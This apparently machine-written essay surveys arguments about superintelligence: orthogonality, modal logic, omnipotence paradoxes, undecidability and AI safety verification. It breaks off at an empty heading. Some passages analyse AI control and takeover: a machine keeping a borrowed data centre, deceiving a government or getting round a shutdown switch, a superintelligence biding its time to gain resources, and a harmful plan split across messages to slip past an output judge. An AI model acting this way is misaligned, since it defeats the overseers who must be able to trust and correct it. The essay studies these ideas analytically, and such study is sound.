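# What can be proved about the capabilities and goals of a superintelligence

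## What kinds of claim are made about superintelligent agents?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have claimed that such an agent could do almost anything, that it could want almost anything, that it would have to be good because it would know what goodness is, or that humans could never understand it. Because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, they rely heavily on definitions, logic, mathematics and comparison with other imagined beings, including God. Some of the claims follow from these alone. Others also depend on facts about machines or the people who build them, which defenders of the claims do not always mention.

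### Two comparative definitions

The modern idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition in general use today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters.

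Bostrom gave a similar definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue's skill was limited to chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, because they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect and do worse than a single person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, since the definition does not depend on the material.

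Both men put the machine far above humans, but neither claims that it reaches the highest possible level of any ability. Being far better than any human doesn't imply having no limits. Nor does it imply being better than all humans working together, and Bostrom wrote only that a superintelligence would "possibly" do better research than all of them combined. Later in the same paper, he wrote that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be "able to bring about almost any possible outcome". He needed that qualification because such power doesn't follow from his definition. It depends on further premises about how much intelligence can achieve in the physical world and what resources the agent would have.

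Good's paper makes a similar move from a definition to a prediction. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so by definition an ultraintelligent machine would be a far better designer than any human. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. This does not follow from the definition. Whether an explosion happens depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and on how long people or machines need to build and test the result. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quoted both this forecast and the definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The forecast was wrong, but that does not count against the definition, which makes no claim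 about whether or when such a machine will be built.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and paperclips

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. If a woman saves money to buy a boat because she loves sailing, then sailing is a final goal and the money is an instrumental one.

The standard illustration for machines is the paperclip maximiser. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that it "seems perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to alter that goal. He pictured it turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would seek metal, energy and its own continued operation only as means to making paperclips, and it need not hate anybody. *The Superintelligent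 Will* (Bostrom 2012) adds a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another that calculates the digits of pi forever. Bostrom generalised from such cases to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at finding means to ends, which Müller and Cannon argue is narrower than the general intelligence in his definition of superintelligence.

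In a part of the 2003 passage that people often overlook, Bostrom also found "nothing implausible" in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity. His reasoning therefore supports the possibility of a devoted servant as much as that of a paperclip maximiser. Someone can accept both possibilities without knowing which to expect.

### What "could" and "cannot" mean

People who argue about superintelligence use "could" and "cannot" in several senses, often in the same paragraph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) illustrates these senses in its opening ten sentences about what can't happen. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Fred cannot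 be the killer, because the evidence rules him out.

*The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), another entry in the encyclopedia, defines logical possibility as consistency with the laws of logic. To prove that something is logically possible, one describes it and shows that the description contains no contradiction. Logicians usually do this by producing a model, a structure in which every statement in the description is true. Contradictory statements cannot all be true in one structure, so a model proves that the description is consistent. A working example is also proof, because whatever is actual is possible "by any account", as the philosopher Mihai Rusu remarks. To prove that something is logically impossible, one derives a contradiction from its description, which shows that no amount of engineering could produce it.

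Failing to find a contradiction proves much less. "The largest prime number" sounds like a coherent description, and it took a proof to show that nothing fits it. Being able to imagine something is even weaker evidence that it is possible. Bostrom's 2012 case for the sand-counting machine starts from the observation that "one can easily conceive" of it. The philosopher Stephen Yablo accepts conceivability as evidence of possibility, but as evidence that later discoveries can overturn. For instance, people can imagine water without hydrogen, and no rule of logic forbids it, but it is impossible because of the nature of water, which chemists had to discover. Philosophers call this metaphysical impossibility, and usually place metaphysical possibility between logical and physical possibility. A critic could say that the paperclip maximiser, too, seems coherent only because nobody yet knows what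 intelligence is.

Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher, similarly thinks people are bad at judging possibilities remote from everyday life, much as they misjudge objects at the edge of their vision. They may know whether a couch could stand on the other side of the room, but a superintelligence is much further from their experience. None of this shows that the paperclip maximiser is impossible, but how easily people can imagine it should carry little weight either way.

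Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, which is a stricter condition than logical possibility. A design that respects those laws is good evidence of physical possibility, and an actual example is better evidence. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was physically possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Human brains likewise prove that a physical object can have human-level intelligence, but there is no such example for superintelligence.

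The range of things people could feasibly build is narrower still, because it depends on their knowledge, money and time. Claims about feasibility therefore go out of date, unlike the sentence about bachelors. "One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour" will become false if somebody builds a fast enough plane.

Claims that an outcome is probable differ from all of these. They require evidence about how such outcomes come about, such as what builders aim for, what methods they use, and how often they fail to achieve those aims. A consistent description of an outcome does not provide this evidence.

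"Could" can also mean only "for all anyone knows". Someone who says that a superintelligence could turn out hostile may mean just that nobody has ruled it out. That claim would be true even if hostile superintelligences were impossible for a reason nobody has found.

### One claim at five strengths

These differences are easiest to see with the example held fixed. Here is the claim about paperclips, stated in five ways:

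1. Some conceivable superintelligence wants only paperclips; its description contains no contradiction.
2. Such a superintelligence could exist under the laws of nature.
3. Humans could build one.
4. Most superintelligences would be like that.
5. The first superintelligence will be like that.

No claim in this list entails the next. At each step, there is a parallel case with a true premise and a false conclusion, which is enough to show that the inference fails.

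An agent can be conceivable without being physically possible. One example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that pursues any reward signal it is given. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* (2013) describes it as the best such agent in theory, up to a finite constant. The definition is consistent, and the reward could be for paperclips, but no computer can run AIXI because the calculation it requires is uncomputable. Since a consistent definition doesn't show that an agent is physically possible, Armstrong gives a separate argument for his view that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe.

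An agent can be physically possible even if humans could not build it. A ball of solid gold the size of the Moon would break no law of nature, but nobody could make one. Armstrong distinguishes between whether an agent can exist in theory, whether it could exist in our world, and whether humans could build it. He says that his results do not "prove" his thesis for agents that humans could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. Bostrom similarly concedes in a footnote to the 2012 paper that, even if nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice, including for people who already knew how to make it intelligent. In the body of the same paper, however, he says that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like paperclips than one with human-like values. This claim about engineering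 may be right, but the conceivability of the paperclip maximiser does not support it.

Even if humans could build such an agent, most of the agents they build might not be like it. Programmers could write chess programs that play to lose, but hardly any do. A claim about "most" agents also has no definite meaning until it specifies the set of designs (every possible design, or only those people would actually try) and how much weight each design gets.

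The last step, from a claim about most possible superintelligences to a claim about the first one built, is the one that people make most readily. The share of designs with a given goal equals the probability that the first machine has that goal only if every design is equally likely to be built. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs and 990 of them have a goal like making paperclips. If the builders pick at random, the chance that the first machine is one of the 990 is 99%. If their methods lead them to one of the other ten half of the time, the chance is 50%. Armstrong gives reasons to doubt that every design is equally likely. A specific team will build the first AIs with specific methods and goals, and will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. He does not say that the team will hit that target, and he notes that programmers commonly get exactly the goal they wrote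 down and realise afterwards that they had wanted something else.

Some of the entailments do run in the opposite direction. If the first superintelligence that humans build will want only paperclips, then humans can build such a thing, it can exist, and its description is consistent. It does not follow that most superintelligences would want only paperclips, since the first might be the only one that does. A contradiction in the description would refute all five claims at once. Impossibility arguments are appealing because one sound derivation of such a contradiction would make it unnecessary to gather evidence about any of the claims.

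Real arguments mix claims of these different strengths. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book. In it, Bostrom says that the first superintelligence "may" have the power to shape the future, "could easily" have final goals unlike those of humans and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit. He concludes that the outcome "could easily" be human extinction. "Could easily" implies a probability too large to ignore, which is a stronger claim than consistency, so the premises have to support such a probability.

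Danaher, who writes in sympathy with people worried about AI, sets out two opposed responses to Bostrom's reasoning. In one, he complains of an "absurdly low modal standard" that gives merely possible scenarios enormous practical importance. He grants that extinction would be so bad that a 5% or 10% risk of it may be enough to matter, but says an infinitesimal risk is not. That seems right, but someone still has to argue that the risk is as high as 5%.

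### The comparison with God

For centuries philosophers of religion have asked what follows from extreme power, knowledge and goodness, and whether one being could have all three. Their arguments already distinguish "impossible" from "improbable". Danaher explains that some critics of theism say the existence of evil makes God's existence impossible, while others say only that it makes God's existence improbable. Critics who claim impossibility must show a contradiction, while the others must weigh cases. Theists have also asked whether an all-knowing being would have to be good. Danaher cites the philosopher Richard Swinburne for the view that it might, and has some sympathy for a similar view of intelligent machines. Good also used theological language, ending the abstract of his paper with the guess that man will construct "the deus ex machina in his own image".

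It is easy to overstate how much a superintelligence would resemble a god. In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) compares divine attributes with those of an artificial superintelligence in a table. He pairs omnipotence with immense computational ability, but adds that the machine would not be omnipotent. He worries that people might treat it as infallible anyway.

The main difference is that theists conceive of God as maximal and, in Anselm's tradition, as existing necessarily, whereas a superintelligence would be finite and made by somebody. A paradox about unlimited power therefore doesn't apply to a machine that is only very powerful. The classical concept of God also includes perfect goodness, whereas neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's requires any goodness.

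Modern versions of Anselm's argument also suppose that God, if he exists at all, exists necessarily. In S5, a standard system of modal logic, it then follows that if God possibly exists, he does exist. This inference fails for a machine, because a paperclip maximiser that could exist may never do so. However, a machine has makers, and facts about them are evidence about the machine, of a kind that theologians lack about God. Bostrom points out that one might predict something of a superintelligence's behaviour before it exists, from knowing who will build it and what goals they will want it to have.

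## Could any agent be able to do everything?

Philosophers call unlimited power omnipotence, and some have argued that nothing could have it. If they are right, no superintelligence could do everything, however well it was built. Some of their reasoning also applies to agents with finite power.

### The paradox of the stone

Suppose that Jane is omnipotent. Could she make a stone so heavy that she could not move it? The argument that she is not omnipotent after all goes like this:

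1. Either Jane can make such a stone or she cannot.
2. If she cannot, there is something she cannot do, namely make the stone.
3. If she can, there is something she cannot do, namely move the stone.
4. Either way there is something she cannot do, so she is not omnipotent.

Step 3 is not quite valid, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* explains. Being able to make the stone doesn't mean that Jane has made it, and she could stay omnipotent forever by never making it. The paradox is therefore a problem only for a being that is omnipotent at all times and could not have been otherwise, which is how theologians have traditionally described God.

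In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*, Hoffman and Rosenkrantz argue that whether an omnipotent agent, Jane, can make a stone she cannot move depends on whether she could lose her omnipotence. If Jane could not exist without being omnipotent, "a stone that Jane cannot move" describes something impossible, like a shapeless cube, and failing to make an impossible thing is no lack of power. If she could lose her omnipotence, she can make the stone and move it on Monday, give up her omnipotence on Tuesday and be unable to move the stone on Wednesday.

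Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, asked more generally whether an omnipotent being can make things that it cannot afterwards control, or make rules that then bind it. He treated these as practically the same question, since a rule that binds its maker puts something beyond the maker's control. If the being can make such a rule, it stops being omnipotent as soon as it does. If it can't, there is already something it cannot do.

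Mackie based his solution on a puzzle about law. If the British parliament can pass a law that forbids any future parliament to socialise banking and also forbids its own repeal, later parliaments are not sovereign. If it cannot, the present parliament is not sovereign. Mackie separated the authority to make ordinary laws from the authority to make laws about parliament's own powers. A parliament with unlimited authority over its own powers could take ordinary law-making away from its successors, so the present parliament cannot have that authority if every parliament at every time can make any ordinary law it likes. He reasoned in the same way about omnipotence. A being might always have unlimited power to act, or it might at some time have unlimited power to decide what other things can do, and use it to make some of them independent. Mackie concluded that no being that lasts through time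 can have omnipotence in a sense that includes both powers.

### Definitions of omnipotence

Descartes thought that God could do anything, including what logic forbids. God could have made it false that twice four is eight. On this view the paradox of the stone poses no problem, because a being that can make contradictions true can make a stone it cannot lift and then lift it. But the view seems to imply that nothing is impossible. If God could make 2 × 4 equal 9, then it is possible that God does so. Necessarily, if God makes 2 × 4 equal 9, then 2 × 4 equals 9. By the standard rules of modal logic, it follows that 2 × 4 could equal 9. A University of Notre Dame lecture, *Omnipotence & omniscience*, raises the stranger question of whether God could bring it about that God had never existed. Nearly all philosophers and theologians reject Descartes's view, although Earl Conee has defended something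 like it by denying that having the power to do something implies that doing it is possible.

Aquinas limited omnipotence to whatever involves no contradiction. George Mavrodes thought in 1963 that this was enough to resolve the paradox of whether an omnipotent being can make a stone it cannot lift, since "a stone that an omnipotent being cannot lift" is contradictory. But "a stone that its maker cannot lift" is not contradictory, since any builder can pour a block of concrete that is too heavy for her to lift. Coming to know that one has never been omnipotent also involves no contradiction, and most people could easily do it. An omnipotent being could not, because the claim would be false of it and nobody can know a falsehood.

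Hoffman and Rosenkrantz give more examples of things that are possible in themselves but beyond an omnipotent agent. No agent can now make a raindrop fall yesterday. Once Parmenides has given a lecture, no agent can bring it about that he lectures for the first time. An omnipotent agent also cannot bring it about both that a snowflake falls and that no omnipotent agent ever exists. Someone with ordinary powers arguably could, by making a snowflake fall in a world that never contains an omnipotent agent.

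Leibniz defines omnipotence in terms of results instead of actions, as the ability to make any possible world the actual one. This handles the stone paradox well, because "There is a stone that one cannot lift" doesn't describe a result until we specify who "one" is. If it is the omnipotent being, the result is impossible, and if it is anybody else, the omnipotent being can arrange it. However, an omnipotent being could hardly bring about a world in which it never existed, so Leibniz has to say that no such world is possible, which means that the omnipotent being exists necessarily. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a definition of power, but Leibniz was happy with it because he already accepted an argument for God's necessary existence.

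Other philosophers have proposed that an omnipotent being is one that can do whatever it is possible for *that being* to do. Alvin Plantinga's counterexample is a creature now known as McEar, whose nature allows him only to scratch his ear. He can do everything possible for him to do, so he is omnipotent by this definition. Edward Wierenga replied that McEar is impossible, because anyone who can scratch his ear can also move his arm, or whatever he scratches it with. That reply doesn't work against a less contrived case that Hoffman and Rosenkrantz describe, an agent with a wide range of powers that is by its nature subject to the laws of physics. It could never make a mountain float in mid-air without a cause, but it would still be omnipotent by this definition because doing so is impossible for it.

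People who compare machines with gods sometimes use a similarly weak standard. Uyar coins the term "technological omnipotence" for the unlimited power people perceive in a device within a limited set of actions, and gives the pocket calculator as an example. McEar is omnipotent in the same sense with respect to his ear.

Erik Wielenberg proposed in 2000 that a being is omnipotent if lack of power is never even part of the reason it can't do something. This excludes McEar, but it doesn't exclude a being merely for being unable to make a round square. But the definition doesn't explain what it means to lack power, which was more or less its purpose.

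Hoffman and Rosenkrantz start from maximal power, meaning overall power that no being could exceed, and distinguish it from infinite power. An agent that could move a feather into infinitely many positions but couldn't move a boulder would have infinitely many powers without being omnipotent. A maximally powerful agent need not be able to do everything that weaker agents can do. For example, if free decisions have no outside cause, only Plato can bring about his own free decision to write a dialogue, but this doesn't make him more powerful than a maximally powerful agent. However, "overall power" has a clear meaning only if there is some way to compare the power of agents who can do different things.

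### Comparing agents by their abilities

The obvious way to compare agents' power is by dominance: as Graham Oppy wrote in 2005, if you can do everything I can do and more, you are more powerful than I am. He also held that nothing can be more powerful than an omnipotent being. Together, these principles imply that an agent is not omnipotent if there could be another with all of its abilities and at least one more. Gordon (2023), in *God, Über-God, and Unter-God*, tests these principles on an imagined "Über-God" that has all of God's abilities and can also do wrong.

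Gordon finds that dominance is hard to define. Taken literally, it never occurs, because every agent has abilities that nobody else could have. For example, only Ann can write Ann's autobiography. One could ignore abilities that involve a particular individual, so that riding a bike counts but riding one particular bike does not. But that still leaves contrived abilities such as lifting a stone while being necessarily omniscient, which God has and Über-God lacks.

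Gordon next tries counting only basic abilities, which are those we exercise without doing something else first, such as moving a finger. He imagines Tip and Tap, who can make the same bodily movements, except that Tap can also wiggle a toe in a way that Tip can't. Tap is locked in a bare room, while Tip's room has switches that control the lights, the heating and much else. Tap dominates Tip in basic abilities, but Tip is obviously more powerful.

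An agent's power also depends on more than the number of things it can do. Gordon compares a baseball pitcher who can throw four kinds of pitch, and succeeds about half the time, with one who can throw only three of the four but almost never fails. The first has the greater range but isn't the more powerful pitcher. Abilities also differ in quality and in robustness, which is roughly how much about the circumstances can stay fixed while the agent is still able to act (a pitcher may be able to throw a change-up even in a strong wind, for example). Gordon's revised principle says that an agent is more powerful if it is better in at least one of these respects and no worse in any other, with regard to the right set of abilities. He has not found the right set but is confident that there is one.

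This difficulty also affects claims about superintelligence. Good's ultraintelligent machine dominates humans in intellectual activities by definition, but it may still be in Tap's position, with superior abilities and no switches. If humans can do some things that the machine cannot, neither dominates the other overall. Calling the machine more powerful overall then requires deciding which abilities matter most, and Good's definition doesn't specify them.

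### Opportunity and opposed wills

Tap has the ability to flick a switch but no opportunity to do so, because there is no switch in the room. Hoffman and Rosenkrantz define power as ability plus opportunity, so a being with every ability would not be omnipotent if circumstances prevented it from acting.

This definition makes it hard to see how there could be two omnipotent agents. Suppose that one tries to move a feather while the other tries to keep it still. Hoffman and Rosenkrantz think that neither would affect the feather. In that case, one agent would be powerless to move it and the other powerless to hold it in place, so neither would be omnipotent. If one of them succeeded instead, the other would not be omnipotent. An agent that fails is not omnipotent even if it has the ability and lacks only the opportunity, because omnipotence requires both.

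Richard Swinburne nevertheless thinks that several omnipotent beings could exist together. If they all knew everything and were morally perfect, they would never disagree about the facts or about what they ought to do. Hoffman and Rosenkrantz object that it may be morally indifferent whether the feather moves, in which case two perfect beings could still want different things. Gordon is not convinced that they must be able to clash. Two wills could be in such harmony that whenever one being wanted the stone moved, the other would want it too. Even if the first *will not* move a stone that the second wants left alone, it does not follow that the first *cannot*. The feather example does show that there cannot be two omnipotent agents whose wills could conflict.

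Two finite agents can both be very powerful without contradiction, even if neither can overcome the other. If two superintelligences wanted incompatible things, at least one would not get what it wanted, but both could still be far more capable than any human. How much either could achieve would depend partly on the other, so nobody could work it out from a description of that agent's intelligence alone.

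### Locks and promises

A locksmith can build a lock that she cannot open. Nobody finds this paradoxical, because she was never supposed to be able to open every lock. Mackie made the same point about a human mechanic who builds a machine he cannot control. He wrote that this description makes perfect sense, so any difficulty must come from the notion of omnipotence. He also remarked in passing that machines "may well be beyond the control of their makers", even though no one thinks that machines have free will.

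The stone therefore puts no upper limit on finite power. An agent that can lift 1,000 tonnes may be able to build a block weighing 2,000 tonnes, and the same reasoning applies to a billion and two billion. The claim that a superintelligence could do literally anything is false if "anything" includes contradictions. But the stone is not a reason to stop worrying about superintelligence, since an agent could be unable to do any of the impossible things in this section and still be able to do everything its opponents fear. A superintelligence could also be in the mechanic's position if it built a successor that it could not control.

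Mackie's question about self-binding rules also applies to finite agents, in a weaker form. Suppose a machine asks a government to lend it a large data centre for a year, and promises to return it together with a valuable invention. Both sides would gain, but once the year is over, the machine would gain even more by keeping the data centre. If it is free to revise every commitment, and decides at each moment by what serves its goals from then on, it will keep the data centre. A government that understands this will refuse, and the machine will lose a deal it wanted. Greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse by giving the machine more ways to break its word.

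To make the promise credible, the machine has to give something up. It could let the government keep a switch that cuts off its power, provided that the machine really could not get round the switch. It would then be using its control over its own future options to remove one of them, much as Mackie's parliament might use its power to limit its successors. An agent therefore cannot both keep every option open and make promises like this one credible.

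The argument covers only some promises. A machine that dealt with the same government every year might keep its word to protect its reputation. One that had promise-keeping among its final goals would not want to break its promises, though it might find that hard to demonstrate. A machine might also get the data centre by deceiving a government that did not understand its position. The limit therefore exists, but it depends on what the agent wants and what others know about it.

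### Situations that nobody could win

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the writer Erik Hoel gives a different argument against the idea that a superintelligent machine would always win. He imagines a machine 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem humans work on. Even a mediocre player would beat it at chess if it had only its king and pawns. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, he thinks great human players could probably win consistently if the machine started 30 seconds late. He argues that people overrate intelligence because they compare players who are equal in everything else.

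Hoel then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent starts with whatever resources it has and must defeat every nation without dying. He says that no strategy wins this game consistently, because humanity has too many people and resources, and the agent would know too little about a chaotic world in which it couldn't even predict next week's weather.

It can be proved that no agent can win from every position. In some chess positions, one side can force a win whatever the other does, so no amount of intelligence will save the losing side from an opponent who plays correctly. This proof doesn't cover Hoel's claims about fallible human opponents, because a cleverer player can exploit their mistakes. He is very probably right when the handicap is as large as the one in his chess game, but he offers no test of the StarCraft figure. His claim that no agent could conquer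 the world, however intelligent, is empirical, and he supports it mostly by analogy. In the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, one reader replied to the point about the weather that an agent needs no forecast if its plan works in any weather.

A more damaging reply starts from Hoel's own claim that a superintelligence would know it was in a no-win situation. If so, it would have no reason to start the war. It could wait, acquire resources by trade or look for an easier way to get what it wants. The same reader thought it would do better to make a safe niche for itself than to try to rule the world, and took this as a reason not to worry. Another thought humans might hand over control by letting machines make more and more of their decisions, until they could no longer manage without the machines. A superintelligence would then never have to play from Hoel's starting position, with one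 unit against a map full of enemy bases.

An agent also needs the opportunity to choose its situations. A chess player can refuse to play without her pieces only if she is allowed to walk away, and a machine may have only bad options if its makers control its hardware and its connections to the outside world. It may get better options by waiting, but only if people provide them or fail to stop it from taking them. How often a superintelligence would face an unwinnable situation therefore depends a good deal on what people let it access.

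## What could no agent compute, know or predict?

No machine that works like a computer can work out the answer to every question that has one, however intelligent it is and however long it runs. Mathematicians have known this since the 1930s, but their proofs rule out less than people often suppose.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish their work and stop, while others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which will happen. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop if there is such a number. Mathematicians have been looking for one since the eighteenth century, and have neither found one nor proved that there is none. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can settle every question of this kind. In modern form, his argument goes like this:

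1. Suppose that someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always outputs correctly whether that program would halt on that input.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
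3. Give D its own text. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. H is wrong either way.
4. So there is no such program as H.

Nothing here depends on how long H is, how fast it runs or who wrote it, so a superintelligence couldn't write H either.

The argument is about programs, so it covers a superintelligence only if a program could do whatever the superintelligence does. The physicist Matthew Fox defends this premise in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He appeals to the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything that a physical system can. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs everything. Quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though very slowly.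 This is good evidence for the thesis, but mathematics alone can't prove a claim about physics. If the thesis were false, some exotic machine might solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. It still couldn't solve the problem for machines like itself, because one could then use it to build an exotic version of D.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could find out whether a program ever stops by running it for long enough. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states, so if it is still running after 2^m steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that this is no help in practice. With only 1,000 bits of memory, the wait could be about 10^301 steps.

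Turing's result also limits what a machine can know. Suppose that a program printed every truth of arithmetic and no falsehoods. Logicians can translate "program P halts on input x" into a statement of arithmetic, so anyone could find out whether P halts on x by waiting for that statement or its negation to appear. This would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. Kurt Gödel had already proved a similar result, his incompleteness theorem, in 1931. If a program could generate all of an agent's beliefs, the agent must therefore either miss some truths of arithmetic or believe some falsehoods, so it could not be omniscient in the sense of knowing every truth. The argument doesn't apply to God's omniscience, since theologians don't suppose that God learns by running a program.

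### One checker for every program

In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice extended Turing's result beyond halting. Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on which output a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

Suppose a program counts as safe if it never sends a certain dangerous command. For any program M, we can write a larger program that runs M, discards its output, and sends the dangerous command if M stops. The larger program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A checker that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

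This rules out a single procedure that is correct for every program, but as Fox stresses, it doesn't rule out verifying a particular program. Every proposed checker fails on some program, but another checker may handle that program correctly. For example, a program whose only instruction is "print 7" clearly never sends a dangerous command. Some much larger programs can also be proved safe. Finding a proof isn't guaranteed, because for any fixed set of true axioms, there are safe programs that can't be proved safe from those axioms. But the existence of such programs doesn't show that a given machine is running one. The same qualification applies to claims that nobody can decide whether a superintelligence is containable.

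Fox also doubts that Rice's theorem covers the traits people most want to check. The theorem applies only to properties shared by all programs that compute the same function, however fast they run, and intelligence may depend on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, Fox suggests, people would have thought it less intelligent. Similarly, a self-driving bus isn't a moral machine if it goes off a cliff while deciding whom to save, however good its eventual answer. He is most confident about superintelligence. A machine that surpasses humans in every intellectual activity has to beat them at bullet chess, where players have hardly any time to think. If superintelligence depends on speed, Rice's theorem can't be used to prove it undecidable. Fox doesn't conclude that it is decidable, and he proves that some traits outside the theorem's scope are undecidable too. He leaves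 the question open until these traits are defined more precisely.

Whether one can always decide if a program is superintelligent depends on the definition. Suppose a program counts as superintelligent if it completes every task on a finite list within a fixed time. Then one can decide whether a program qualifies by running it on each task until the time is up, though the list might be impossibly long. Suppose instead that the definition covers tasks of unlimited length and allows more time for longer ones. Take a superintelligent program, assuming there is one, and alter it so that when it receives a task n symbols long, it first runs some other program M for n steps and outputs nonsense if M has stopped by then. If M runs forever, the altered program is as good as the original apart from a slight delay. If M stops, the altered program fails at every task above a certain length. As long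 as a slight delay doesn't disqualify a program, a method that could always decide which programs are superintelligent could also decide which programs halt, and no method can do that. So Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle the matter, but a variant of its proof shows that superintelligence is undecidable under definitions of the second kind.

### Machines designed to be checked

Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build AI systems from parts and operations they have already proved safe, instead of building an arbitrary system and trying to check it afterwards. Infinitely many programs could be built this way, and each would come with a proof of safety.

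The simplest design from Melo and colleagues is a filter. A second program, the judge, inspects each output of the AI and replaces any it rejects with a default output that it is certain to approve. If the AI always stops, which a time limit can ensure, everything that leaves the system has passed the judge, and nobody needs to understand how the AI works. The guarantee assumes that the judge recognises every bad output, and Melo and colleagues admit that writing such a program is the main difficulty in practice. It is harder still when the system acts repeatedly, because a judge that inspects one message at a time may approve a hundred messages that together carry out a harmful plan.

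In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, the mathematician José Pascual Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much stronger claim that no AI can be both truly general and verifiably safe for as long as it runs. He concedes that one can in principle verify a fixed, finite system at a single moment. But a general AI would rewrite itself, and no algorithm can determine for every self-rewriting system whether a safety property will survive the next change. He thinks a second AI couldn't solve this by supervising the first, because any adequate supervisor would be just as general and so just as hard to verify.

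This theorem is also about all systems at once. A machine could rewrite most of itself but keep the filter of Melo and colleagues, and all its outputs would still pass the judge. Gumbau Mezquita says such shields sacrifice generality because they limit which programs the machine can become. His conclusion may be right by that standard, but neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's requires a machine to be able to become any program. A machine with a permanent filter that rarely intervened could still be far better than humans in nearly every field.

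The way engineers build their machines is a more pressing problem. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if people had to control an intelligent machine that was a complete black box, it might as well have come from outer space, and "we would be toast", but that fortunately people design the machines themselves. Fox replies that engineers have little understanding of how the most advanced systems work, and fears that future ones will be so inscrutable that they may as well have come from outer space. If so, the cause is the engineers' methods, not Turing's theorem. Theorems like Turing's and Rice's also do not rule out strong evidence that falls short of proof. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed dozens of impossibility results and concluded that those about deduction rule out only 100% guarantees of security.

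### Logical omniscience

Even when a computer could in principle answer a question, an agent may not have the time to do so. In most formal models of knowledge in philosophy, however, an agent that knows some facts also knows everything that follows logically from them, a property called logical omniscience. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, objects that no mortal has ever come close to this. He knows the rules of chess, for example, but not whether White can force a win, although the answer follows from the rules. Anyone who infers that a superintelligence with enough data would know everything the data imply is also assuming logical omniscience.

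Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can work out fairly easily that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but they cannot easily find the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers contain the same information, so it is hard to say whether these people know the factors. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is the ability to answer a family of questions in a reasonable amount of time. People know a fast method for multiplying, but the fastest known method for factoring on an ordinary computer takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits.

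Being able to combine every method it knows with every other does not make an agent able to compute everything, as Alan Cobham showed in 1965. He listed some basic functions that are easy to compute, including addition and multiplication, and some rules for making new functions from old ones, such as applying one function to the result of another. These rules produce exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. An agent could therefore know how to compute all of these functions and still be unable to compute many others.

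Aaronson admits that this doesn't solve the problem of logical omniscience. Perfect chess on an n × n board isn't on Cobham's list, because the time it needs provably grows exponentially with n. But on the ordinary board perfect play takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60, and any fixed number counts as polynomial. Nobody can play perfect chess because that number is so large, and the axioms don't take its size into account. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need more than 10^34 years, and one a million times faster would still need more than 10^28 years.

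### Searching with and without a shortcut

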